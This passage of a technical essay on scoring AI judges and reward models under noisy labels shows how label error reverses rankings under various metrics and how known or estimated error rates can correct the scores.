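The first term is the clean score scaled down, and it keeps the order of any two judges as long as ε is below one half. The bracket in the second term depends only on the judge's report. For squared error it is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. For absolute error it is always 1. For error rate (one minus accuracy) it is also always 1, because a verdict is wrong under exactly one of the two labels.

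| Value of S(p, 1) + S(p, 0) | p = 0.60 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.905 | 0.980 |
| Log loss | 1.43 | 1.83 | 3.05 | 4.62 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Label noise adds a penalty for confidence to both squared error and log loss, even when the confidence is justified. At ε = 0.2, a judge that knows every answer for certain gets its best expected score by reporting 0.80, because the labels contradict it a fifth of the time. A judge that believes its answer is right with probability 0.95 does best by reporting 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. A reward model would make the same adjustment by shrinking the difference between two responses' scores from 2.94 to 1.21. Its pairwise accuracy would not change, but its log loss on the noisy labels would improve.

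### A reversal

The table shows the expected scores of three invented judges on perfect labels and on labels with uniform flips at ε = 0.2. Lower scores are better. Judge A always gives its verdict a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Judge B gives 0.80 and is right 97% of the time. Judge C gives 0.75 and is right 92% of the time.

| Score | Labels | A | B | C |
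|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | perfect | 0.0475 | 0.0580 | 0.1025 |
| Squared error | 20% flipped | 0.2095 | 0.1708 | 0.1865 |
| Log loss | perfect | 0.199 | 0.265 | 0.376 |
| Log loss | 20% flipped | 0.729 | 0.525 | 0.560 |
| Absolute error | perfect | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.290 |
| Absolute error | 20% flipped | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.374 |
| Error rate | perfect | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Error rate | 20% flipped | 23.0% | 21.8% | 24.8% |

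A has the lowest squared error on perfect labels but the highest on flipped labels. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.905 = 0.2095 for A, mostly from the second term, and 0.6 × 0.0580 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.1708 for B.

B overtaking A may be acceptable, since B's verdicts are more often right. But C also overtakes A, even though C is less accurate and less well calibrated than A, and its only advantage is that it is more cautious.

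A small share of flipped labels can reverse the ranking. B overtakes A once ε passes about 4.3% under squared error, or about 4.9% under log loss. The threshold is lower for pairs of judges whose clean scores are close and whose confidence differs a lot. If two judges make the same mix of confident and hesitant reports, their surcharges cancel and no flip rate below one half can reverse their ranking. Because the surcharge depends only on the reports, an evaluator can check for this danger without any labels, and can correct the scores if ε is known.

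Li and colleagues found a reversal on a real benchmark. They compared JEV, an inexpensive judge that returns only label probabilities, with GPT-6 Astra on 240 answers from HaluEval, where the task is to decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. On the original labels JEV had the better Brier score, 0.176 against 0.245, and the better log loss, 0.413 against 0.524. After human reviewers replaced 28 of the labels, GPT-6 Astra led on both, with a Brier score of 0.032 against 0.062 and a log loss of 0.070 against 0.108. (Their Brier score adds the squared errors for both possible labels, which makes it twice as large as the one in the table above.)

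GPT-6 Astra was also the more confident judge. On the full set of 3,000 answers, it gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 on 2,883, compared with 2,491 for JEV. The published averages imply that each corrected label lowered GPT-6 Astra's total squared error by about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2, and JEV's by about 1.0. The bad labels therefore increased the more confident judge's squared error more, as the formula predicts.

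Uniform flips can't be the whole explanation, though. They would leave the order of accuracies unchanged, but JEV led 87.5% to 86.7% before the review and trailed 95.8% to 98.3% after it. The original lead was only two answers, so chance could account for the reversal. The errors also ran mostly in one direction. Of the 24 labels that both judges contradicted and the reviewers found to be wrong, 23 had marked a supported answer as hallucinated. The reviewers checked only the answers on which at least one judge disagreed with the label, plus six others, so any wrong label that both judges matched would probably still be there.

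### Scores that uniform flips cannot reorder

Absolute error and error rate kept the three judges in order because the bracketed term is constant for each of these losses. A loss with this property is called symmetric. In *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) trace the idea to Manwani and Sastry's 2013 work on training classifiers with randomly flipped labels.

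Most of this research is about training, where the question is whether the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. Ranking judges requires more, because the order of every pair must stay the same. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proved in *An Average Classification Algorithm* that, excluding losses that ignore the label, a loss keeps the order of any two classifiers at every flip rate below one half if and only if its values under the two labels add up to the same constant for every report. An AI judge on a yes/no test is a classifier in their sense, so the theorem applies directly.

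It also means that no score can both single out the honest probability in every case and keep every ranking intact under uniform flips. Suppose the true probability of yes is one half. The expected score of a report p is then half of S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). If that sum is constant, every report has the same expected score, so a judge that honestly reports 0.5 gains nothing over one that reports 0.99.

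The same limit applies in training. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) show that the ideal classifier under a symmetric loss identifies the likelier class but not its probability. They warn against such losses for systems that must decline to answer when unsure, which is how Li and colleagues wanted to use a judge's confidence. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a non-symmetric loss symmetric, but by the argument above, the resulting loss can no longer single out honest probabilities.

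Absolute error is a poor alternative for scoring judges. It kept A, B and C in the right order by its own standard, but A could have lowered its expected error from 0.095 to 0.05 by reporting 1.00 every time. Error rate is safer. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that it is a proper score, though not a strictly proper one. A judge can't improve its expected score by misreporting its probabilities, but a judge that reports 0.51 scores the same as one that reports 0.99 if their verdicts agree.

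A wrong label can add only a limited amount to squared error, but an unlimited amount to log loss. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this may make squared error a reasonable compromise, and some of their experiments support it. They corrupted 60% of the training labels in a set of handwritten digits and tested the resulting networks on clean labels. Accuracy was 58.9% after training with log loss, 97.7% with squared error and 98.0% with absolute error. On a set of newswire topics with the same share of bad labels, however, squared error did worse than log loss, 40.8% against 46.7%. The limit does not prevent a ranking from reversing either. In the comparison of A and B, squared error reversed the order at a slightly lower flip rate than log loss did.

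Swapping the two responses in a pair flips the sign of the difference between their rewards, and it also flips the correct label. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that symmetric losses order any two reward models correctly even when labels are wrong more often for pairs whose second response is better. That works if the responses were placed in random order. The errors of a rater who favours the first response then fall equally on all kinds of pairs, and only the average error rate matters.

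It does not work for a case they use as motivation, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. Suppose GPT-4's response always comes first and is better in half the pairs. The annotator labels all of those pairs correctly but gets 40% of the others wrong. One reward model has a similar bias. It is right whenever GPT-4's response is better and wrong on 30% of the other pairs, for an error rate of 15%. Another reward model is wrong on 20% of the pairs where GPT-4's response is better and right on the rest, for an error rate of 10%. Measured against the annotator's labels, their error rates are 23% and 30%, so the worse reward model ranks higher. Shuffling the order of the responses would not change these numbers, because the bias depends on which model wrote the response, not on its position.

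### When a majority vote helps and when it distorts

When judges are meant to report the share of users who prefer an answer, majority-vote labels bias the ranking. If 60% of users prefer answer A, a majority of five randomly drawn users prefers it with probability 0.683. Squared error then favors reports near 0.68, so a judge that reports 0.70 beats one that correctly reports 0.60. Averaging the five votes instead would keep the label unbiased and make it less noisy than a single vote.

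The distortion also makes calibration checks unreliable, which test whether a judge that reports 60% confidence is right about 60% of the time. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers an ideal classifier that predicts the exact split of human opinion on every item. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so on items that split 60–40 it reports 60% confidence but is right 100% of the time. It therefore scores as badly miscalibrated on the usual measures.

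Calibrating a model on majority labels can make its probabilities match individual annotators' labels less well. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using an artificial data set in which annotators split 70–30 on one cluster of items and agreed on the others. They applied temperature scaling, which changes a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and chose that number using majority labels. The average calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against majority labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from individual annotators.

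In the same paper, Tao and colleagues also chose the temperature using one randomly drawn annotation per item. On all four benchmarks, the result was as well calibrated as when they used the full distribution of annotations. Real annotators labelled blurry images and pairs of sentences for two of the benchmarks, and the other two used simulated annotators. The experiment adjusted one model rather than ranking several, but it relies on the same property of log loss, so it is encouraging evidence for using single votes.

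If the target is a fact, a majority vote usually helps. When five raters are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. At that flip rate, C is last again under squared error, but B still beats A, with an expected squared error of 0.091 against 0.094. A ranks first again only when the flip rate is below 4.3%, which takes seven raters, whose majority is wrong 3.3% of the time. Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller.

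When the target is a fact, the proportion of votes for an answer is generally not the probability that the answer is correct, so it makes a poor label. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and five independent raters are each right 80% of the time. If they split 3–2, the majority is right with probability 80%, not 60%. If they split 4–1, the probability is 98.5%, not 80%. Scoring judges by squared error against the vote proportions would therefore favour underconfident judges. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting gave underconfident probabilities across 39 data sets labelled by people, and also in crowds of language models. Methods that model the raters, such as Dawid–Skene, were overconfident.

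## Judges that give verdicts: accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUC and kappa under label error

Accuracy is the usual score for judges that give only a verdict. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, with a probability below one half, accuracy ranks the judges in the same order as it would with correct labels. Diochnos points out that this holds even when none of the classifiers is perfect. However, labels are not equally likely to be wrong in a benchmark whose raters flag anything doubtful as harmful.

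### Accuracy when one class is mislabelled more often

Suppose 10% of the items in a safety benchmark are harmful. Sensitivity is the proportion of harmful items that a judge flags, and specificity is the proportion of harmless items that it passes. Judge A has 0.90 for both. Judge B has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.98, so it misses most harmful items but raises few false alarms.

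With perfect labels, B is more accurate than A, at 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.912 against 0.900. If the raters mislabel 20% of the harmless items as harmful, A's measured accuracy falls to 0.756 and B's to 0.739, so A ranks first.

The reversal happens because the errors change how much each kind of mistake counts. If π is the true share of harmful items, measured accuracy is

a constant + π(1 − 2e1) × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − 2e0) × specificity.

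With perfect labels, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity toward accuracy in this benchmark. With e0 = 0.2, it counts 5.4 times as much. Judge A leads by 0.60 on sensitivity and judge B leads by 0.08 on specificity, so A scores higher whenever the ratio is below 7.5, which happens once e0 exceeds about 0.083.

Many safety teams would prefer A anyway, but the label error could as easily have favored B. If raters overlook harmful items, sensitivity loses weight and B's lead becomes more secure. Once e1 exceeds one half, missing harmful content raises a judge's measured accuracy. The strictest citation judge tested by Leung and colleagues comes close, with an e1 of 0.47. If its verdicts were used as gold labels, another judge's ability to accept supported citations would count for 6% of what it should.

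### Why balanced accuracy keeps its order

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that gives the same verdict on every item scores 0.5, however common that verdict is among the labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for a reason unrelated to label error. Developers often use a judge to compare how frequently two AI models misbehave. If the true rates differ by Δ, the judge will on average measure a difference of J × Δ, where Youden's J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Judge A has a J of 0.80 and judge B has 0.28, so if one model misbehaves 10 points more often than another, A will on average show a difference of 8 points and B one of 2.8. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. The argument assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for both models, which is false if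 the judge favours answers from its own model family.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each ranking five models. Choosing the judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Serious candidates would have error rates closer together, and the advantage might differ. The simulated gold labels also had no errors.

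When the labels do contain errors, J shrinks by a factor that all judges share. Let u be the proportion of truly harmful items among those labelled harmful, and v the proportion among those labelled harmless. A judge flags a truly harmful item with probability s and a truly harmless one with probability f, so its J is s − f. If its verdicts are unrelated to the label errors once the truth is fixed, it flags us + (1 − u)f of the items labelled harmful and vs + (1 − v)f of those labelled harmless. Measured J is the difference between the two:

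(u − v)(s − f) = (u − v)J.

u and v depend only on the labels. In the example, 28% of the items are labeled "harmful" but only 10% are harmful, so u is 0.10/0.28 = 0.357, and v is 0. Measured J is 0.286 for A and 0.100 for B, which gives balanced accuracies of 0.643 and 0.550. On perfect labels, their balanced accuracies were 0.900 and 0.640, so A scores higher in both cases.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relation for classifiers in general. It also shows that balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) is the only weighted sum of the two error rates, up to scale, that has such a relation under every corruption of this type. Accuracy weights the two error rates differently unless the classes are equally common, so it has such a relation only in special cases such as uniform flips.

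Their proof holds for any proportion of positive labels, so it covers benchmarks built with equal numbers of items with each label, as some are. On those benchmarks accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so the ranking by accuracy is protected too. But the protected ranking is the one by balanced accuracy, which puts A first even though B makes fewer mistakes on traffic that is 10% harmful. Choosing between A and B still requires deciding how bad a missed harmful item is compared with a false alarm.

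The shared factor can be very small when one class is rare. If 1% of the items are harmful and raters mislabel 5% of the harmless ones, only 17% of the items labelled harmful are actually harmful. A 10-point gap in balanced accuracy then shrinks to 1.7 points.

### AUC for judges that give scores

A reward model, or a judge that rates harmfulness from 1 to 10, gives a verdict only after someone picks a cutoff. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as one half.

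To see what label error does to AUC, suppose we draw one item labelled harmful and one labelled harmless. Let α be the proportion of items labelled harmful that are actually harmless, and β the proportion of items labelled harmless that are actually harmful.

- Both labels are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the first item scores higher with probability AUC.
- Both labels are wrong with probability αβ, and the first item scores higher with probability 1 − AUC.
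- Otherwise the two items belong to the same true class, so the first scores higher half the time, counting ties as before.

Adding these up gives (1 − α − β) × AUC + (α + β)/2. Menon and colleagues derived the same formula by averaging balanced error over all cutoffs. Since 1 − α − β equals u − v, AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor as J. With the labels in the example, true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would be measured as 0.661 and 0.643.

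*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (Haddad, 2022) extended the result to discounted cumulative gain, a measure used in web search that gives most credit for relevant results near the top of the list. The proof assumes the same error rates for every search query. Haddad warns that if the rates vary, the noise can make the worse system look better. The same can happen with reward models when evaluators compute AUC separately for each prompt and then average, since raters are likely to make more mistakes on some prompts than on others.

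Not every balanced measure has this protection. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that scoring a classifier's outputs with a non-symmetric loss, such as log loss averaged over the two classes, instead of scoring its verdicts adds terms that depend on those outputs.

### Kappa and F1

Cohen's kappa is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e). Here P_o is the proportion of items on which the judge matches the label, and P_e is the proportion on which the two would match by luck alone, given how often each says yes. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, write out the two-class case. In terms of J their formula becomes

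κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − p) + p(1 − π)],

where p is the proportion of items that the judge flags. Class-dependent error multiplies the numerator by 1 − e1 − e0 for every judge. In the denominator it replaces π with the proportion of items labelled harmful, and the effect of that change depends on p, which differs between judges. Nothing therefore guarantees that kappa keeps its order.

Kappa ranks A and B the same way on both sets of labels, but it can fail, as a third judge, C, shows. C has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. The table also includes F1 and the Matthews correlation. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged items divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number labelled harmful. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels coded as 0 and 1.

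| Measure | Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | perfect | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.942 |
| Accuracy | 20% of harmless items mislabelled | 0.756 | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Balanced accuracy | perfect | 0.900 | 0.640 | 0.790 |
| Balanced accuracy | 20% of harmless items mislabelled | 0.643 | 0.550 | 0.604 |
| Kappa | perfect | 0.590 | 0.364 | 0.643 |
| Kappa | 20% of harmless items mislabelled | 0.321 | 0.134 | 0.266 |
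| F1 | perfect | 0.643 | 0.405 | 0.674 |
| F1 | 20% of harmless items mislabelled | 0.470 | 0.205 | 0.355 |
| Matthews correlation | perfect | 0.625 | 0.393 | 0.649 |
| Matthews correlation | 20% of harmless items mislabelled | 0.334 | 0.210 | 0.347 |

Kappa and F1 both rank C above A on perfect labels and below A on the faulty ones. Kappa's ranking reverses once raters mislabel about 4% of the harmless items. Uniform flips can also reverse it, at a rate of about 5%, so kappa lacks the guarantee that accuracy has under uniform flips. Kappa is safer on balanced benchmarks, because when half the labels are yes, its denominator is one half for every judge and it equals measured J.

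Label error does not change the order of judges ranked by Matthews correlation, because its denominator is the product of one factor for the labels and one for the judge, and label error changes only the label factor.

Kappa is still a common measure of judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares it across ten medical studies. The review cites one study, with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, to show the effect of one rating category dominating. But 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 even when there are only two categories and each rater uses both equally often, so those two numbers alone are weak evidence of imbalance.

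*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions. One AI judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on unauthorised file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two other violations. The benchmark's developers attribute the low values to the rarity of those violations. In a hypothetical set of 100 items where humans mark two as violations and the judge flags only one different item, they agree on 97 items, but kappa is −0.01.

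Changing the measure would not fix this comparison, because balanced accuracy is also just below chance, at 0.495. With only two positive labels, no measure can distinguish a judge that tends to miss violations from one that was unlucky on these two.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because its labels are deliberately skewed. It uses raw agreement and two adjusted coefficients instead. One of these coefficients, PABAK, equals twice the raw agreement minus one when there are two categories, so it ranks judges exactly as accuracy does, and its ranking reverses whenever the accuracy ranking does.

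### What shuffling a pair can fix

In a pairwise test the two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second is better". Collot and colleagues consider accuracy suitable for such tests because the labels are balanced. Randomising the order of the responses produces this balance, but balance alone doesn't account for raters who favour one position.

Suppose that raters are always right when the first response is better but wrong 40% of the time when the second is. An AI judge with a similar bias is right on every pair whose first response is better and on 70% of the rest, for an accuracy of 85%. An unbiased judge is right on 88% of both kinds. If the judges see the responses in the same order as the raters did, the biased judge's accuracy against the raters' labels is 77.0% and the unbiased judge's is 72.8%.

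Shuffling each pair again before showing it to the judges removes the problem. Labels are then wrong 20% of the time whichever response comes first. The biased judge's measured accuracy is 71.0%, and the even-handed judge's is still 72.8%. A reward model that scores each response separately doesn't take their order as input, so position bias in the labels can't favour it.

Shuffling does not correct for a preference for length or style. If the biased judge in the example preferred the longer response instead of the first, it would keep its false lead however often the evaluator reordered the responses in each pair.

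Length is easy to measure, however, so an evaluator can redefine the classes as "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better". The raters' bias then becomes class-dependent error, and balanced accuracy over the two labelled classes ranks the judges correctly, at 75.0% and 77.1%. This result is derived from the algebra, not from an experiment. The method works only if the label errors within each class are unrelated to the judges' mistakes. A bias towards confident tone or neat formatting would need its own classes.

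### When errors fall on particular items

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) predicts that hard or ambiguous items are mislabeled more often. If so, accuracy can rank judges in the wrong order even if the label errors affect both classes equally.

Suppose half the items in a test are easy and always correctly labelled, and half are hard and mislabelled 40% of the time. One judge errs on 2% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, for an error rate of 11%. A second judge errs on 8% and 10%, for a rate of 9%. Measured against the noisy labels, their error rates are 23% and 25%, so the worse judge ranks higher. This happens because a mistake on a hard item adds only a fifth as much to the measured rate as a mistake on an easy one, and the second judge is better only on the hard items.

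Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a weaker guarantee that holds under this kind of error. If the flip rate can vary from item to item, but at each item is the same for both classes and below one half, then the classifier with the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels is also the best on perfect ones. They also proved that any other classifier's shortfall from the best possible accuracy on perfect labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its shortfall on the noisy ones, where ρ is the highest flip rate on any item. For ρ = 0.4 the multiplier is 5.

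That result is about learning the best classifier, and ranking two flawed judges requires a stronger condition. When every item has a definite right answer, the same algebra shows that the judges will be ranked correctly, given enough items, if the better judge's true error rate is less than 1 − 2ρ times the worse judge's. With flip rates of up to 20% (ρ = 0.2), a judge that errs on 5% of items will rank ahead of one that errs on 10%, but a judge that errs on 8% is not guaranteed to.

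Balanced accuracy works well under class-dependent error but does worse than accuracy here. Menon and colleagues show that this kind of error can change which classifier has the highest balanced accuracy. Suppose that, of 1,000 items, 100 are plainly harmful, 700 are plainly harmless and 200 are harmless but borderline. Raters mislabel 60 of the borderline items as harmful and get everything else right. A perfect judge flags 100 of the 160 items labelled harmful and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.81. An overcautious judge that also flags all 200 borderline items scores 0.92. Accuracy ranks the two judges correctly, at 94% for the perfect judge and 86% for the overcautious one.

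Class-dependent and item-dependent error thus call for different measures, and none of these measures is safe for an evaluator who suspects both. Auditing a sample of easy and hard items from each class would at least show which kind of error is larger.

For AUC, Menon and colleagues obtain a similar bound under stricter conditions:

- Flip rates must depend on a score that puts items in the same order as their true probability of being positive.
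- They must be highest where that probability is near one half, and fall towards the clear cases on either side.
- As the probability rises, the flip rate for positives minus the flip rate for negatives must not increase.

Raters who are unsure about borderline items could satisfy these conditions, but raters who reward length probably don't, because they can mislabel a pair whose shorter answer is clearly correct.

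All these theorems also require the two error rates to add up to less than one on every item. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) stresses that labels don't meet this requirement if they agree with the truth only on average. A single pair on which most raters choose the longer but wrong answer violates it, however good the other labels are. Little theory yet covers arbitrary errors of this sort. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best balanced error and AUC that any classifier could reach on a task. It allows for corrupted labels but excludes error that varies freely from item to item, because recovering the true probabilities would require further assumptions.

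## Correcting scores for label error, with known and with estimated error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a true yes is mislabeled (e1) and how often a true no is mislabeled (e0) can correct the scores in two ways. One changes the score itself, and the other changes the judge's probability before scoring it. Both assume that label errors are independent of the judge's output given the true label.

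### Correcting the score

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted the first repair from earlier work on training classifiers with noisy labels. With S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) again standing for the scores of report p against a yes and a no, the corrected scores are

label yes: [(1 − e0)S(p, 1) − e1S(p, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

label no: [(1 − e1)S(p, 0) − e0S(p, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

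If an item's true answer is yes, its label is yes with probability 1 − e1 and no with probability e1. When we weight the two corrected scores by these probabilities and add them, the S(p, 0) terms cancel. The coefficients of S(p, 1) add up to (1 − e0)(1 − e1) − e0e1, which equals 1 − e0 − e1 and cancels the denominator. The expected corrected score is therefore S(p, 1), the score on a perfect label. The same argument works for items whose true answer is no.

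Uniform flips at ε = 0.2 put the two invented judges in the wrong order. One assigns its verdicts a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, and the other assigns 0.80 and is right 97% of the time. For the 0.95 judge, the corrected squared error is (0.8 × 0.0025 − 0.2 × 0.9025)/0.6 = −0.2975 when the label agrees with its verdict and 1.2025 when it doesn't. Labels agree with this judge 77% of the time, so its average is 0.0475, the same as on perfect labels. The 0.80 judge averages 0.0580, so it ranks second again. A single corrected score can be negative or greater than one, so only the averages are meaningful.

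The correction can also be read as replacing the label z, coded as 1 or 0, with (z − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1). At ε = 0.2, a yes becomes 1.33 and a no becomes −0.33. The new label averages 1 when the truth is yes and 0 when it is no, so unlike the raw label, it is an unbiased proxy in Patton's sense. Scoring judges against it by squared error or log loss gives Liu and Chen's corrected score, apart from a term that is the same for every judge.

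The correction increases the variance of the scores. It multiplies the distance between a report's two possible scores by 1/(1 − e0 − e1), which is 1.67 when 20% of labels are flipped and 10 when 45% are. For the 0.95 judge at ε = 0.2, the standard deviation of the squared error on one item rises from 0.20 with clean labels to 0.63 with corrected noisy labels. Liu and Chen's formula for the variance has the square of 1 − e0 − e1 in its denominator, so the variance grows without limit as e0 + e1 approaches one. At exactly one, the labels carry no information and no correction exists.

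The same formula works for verdicts. In the safety benchmark where raters mislabelled 20% of the harmless items, one judge had a true error rate of 10.0% and another had 8.8%, but the faulty labels gave 24.4% and 26.1%. With e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0, the corrected error is

- 0 for flagging an item labelled harmful
- 1.25 for flagging an item labelled harmless
- 1 for passing an item labelled harmful
- −0.25 for passing an item labelled harmless.

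The averages return to 10.0% and 8.8%. An evaluator who knows the error rates can therefore rank judges by accuracy even when raters mislabel one class more often than the other.

The assumed rates have to be close to the real ones. If the assumed flip rate is too low, part of the penalty for confidence remains, in proportion to the shortfall. In the example with the 0.95 and 0.80 judges, assuming a flip rate of 17% when the real rate is 20% still ranks the wrong judge first. An assumed rate that is too high rewards confidence, whether or not it is justified.

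### Changing the judge's probability instead

The second repair, often called forward correction, leaves the score alone. It converts the judge's probability that the true answer is yes into a probability that the *label* is yes:

e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p.

At ε = 0.2, a report of 0.95 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.68. The evaluator then scores these adjusted reports against the noisy labels.

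For squared error, this keeps every pair of judges in the right order. Let t be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The label's average is e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)t, so the adjusted report differs from it by (1 − e0 − e1)(p − t). The expected squared error is therefore

(1 − e0 − e1)²(p − t)² + the variance of the label given the truth.

The variance is the same for every judge. The gap between two judges is multiplied by (1 − e0 − e1)², so it shrinks but never changes sign. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.36, and the gap between the two example judges shrinks from 0.0105 to 0.0038.

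That smaller gap is no harder to detect than the gap between corrected scores. On every item, the difference between two judges' adjusted squared errors is (1 − e0 − e1)² times the difference between their corrected squared errors. This constant factor scales the gap and its standard error equally, so under squared error the two methods give the same ranking on any set of labels, with the same statistical uncertainty.

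| Score | Labels and repair | 0.95 judge | 0.80 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | perfect | 0.0475 | 0.0580 |
| Squared error | 20% flipped, no repair | 0.2095 | 0.1708 |
| Squared error | 20% flipped, corrected score | 0.0475 | 0.0580 |
| Squared error | 20% flipped, adjusted report | 0.1771 | 0.1809 |
| Log loss | perfect | 0.199 | 0.265 |
| Log loss | 20% flipped, no repair | 0.729 | 0.525 |
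| Log loss | 20% flipped, corrected score | 0.199 | 0.265 |
| Log loss | 20% flipped, adjusted report | 0.539 | 0.550 |

Under log loss the adjusted reports also put these two judges in the right order, but they can reverse the order of other pairs of imperfect judges. This can happen even though log loss stays proper, because the adjustment turns the true probability for the answer into the true probability for the label. Suppose a third judge always reports 0.999 and is right 97% of the time. On perfect labels its log loss is 0.208, slightly worse than the 0.95 judge's 0.199. With adjusted reports on flipped labels, its log loss is 0.525, slightly better than the 0.95 judge's 0.539.

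The reversal happens because the adjustment removes most of the penalty for extreme overconfidence. On perfect labels, the log loss for a wrong answer is 6.9 at a confidence of 0.999 and 3.0 at 0.95. At ε = 0.2, the adjustment changes these confidences to 0.799 and 0.77, and the log loss when the label disagrees is then 1.61 or 1.47. This is an advantage in small test sets, because the adjusted log loss can't exceed 1.61, whereas the corrected log loss of the 0.999 judge is either −2.3 or 9.2 on each item.

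Brehmer and Gneiting examine a 2012 proposal for scoring forecasts of continuous quantities, which allows for measurement error by blurring each observation before comparing it with the forecast. They show that the resulting score isn't proper, and that adding the noise to the forecast instead makes it proper. The equivalent mistake with labels, at ε = 0.2, would be to soften every yes to 0.8 and every no to 0.2. The softened label would then average 0.68 when the truth is yes, so a judge that knew the answer for certain would do best to report 0.68 rather than 1.

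### Forecasts checked against faulty instruments

Weather forecasters face this problem because the observations they check forecasts against contain errors. Slides from a verification workshop at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF (2007), contrast adding observation error to the forecast, which attributes the error to the forecast, with removing it from the observations, which attributes it to the observations. These approaches resemble the repairs above, and the slides note that the choice between them is important for forecasts of categories.

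*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) showed that when observations contain errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and constructed a correction. The corrected score, averaged over the observations that a given truth could produce, must equal the score against that truth. Only one formula meets this condition for yes/no events, so Ferro's correction must be the same as Liu and Chen's. Ferro illustrated the benefits of allowing for observation error on three data sets, including forecasts of tornadoes and of aircraft icing.

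Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, proposed a correction that averages the ordinary score over the values the truth might have had, given the observation. They proved that it has the same mean as Ferro's correction and that its variance is never larger. If the truth and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, their formula implies that Ferro's correction has 16 times the variance of theirs for a forecast with the right mean.

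They also studied rainfall, with errors that multiply the true amount instead of adding to it. In that setting, the uncorrected log score was centred on the wrong value and could also vary too little, so it could look precise despite being wrong. Their corrections restored the right average in each setting, but using them requires knowing the distributions of both the truth and the error.

This lower-variance correction doesn't carry over to AI judges without further work. The means are equal for a single fixed forecast, but a judge's report varies from item to item, and a good judge's report contains information about the truth that the label lacks. Averaging over the truth given only the label ignores that information. If yes and no are equally common and ε = 0.2, the method would give the 0.95 judge a squared error of 0.307 and the 0.80 judge 0.238. This ranks the two judges in the wrong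 order, by a wider margin than with no correction.

### Estimating the error rates from agreement

Few benchmarks have known error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate them when several raters label the same items and the right answers are unknown. Their method starts with a guess at each answer, such as the majority vote, and calculates each rater's error rates against those guesses. It then uses the rates to reweight the votes and revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

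The rates come from the pattern of agreement between raters. Liu and Chen give a version simple enough to solve by hand, which treats the raters as draws from a pool with average error rates e1 and e0. Suppose that raters say yes to 31% of items, that two randomly chosen raters both say yes to 19.9%, and that three all say yes to 15.43%. Let π be the true share of yes items, h the probability that a rater says yes to a true yes, and f the probability that a rater says yes to a true no. If raters err independently, then

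πh + (1 − π)f = 0.31

πh² + (1 − π)f² = 0.199

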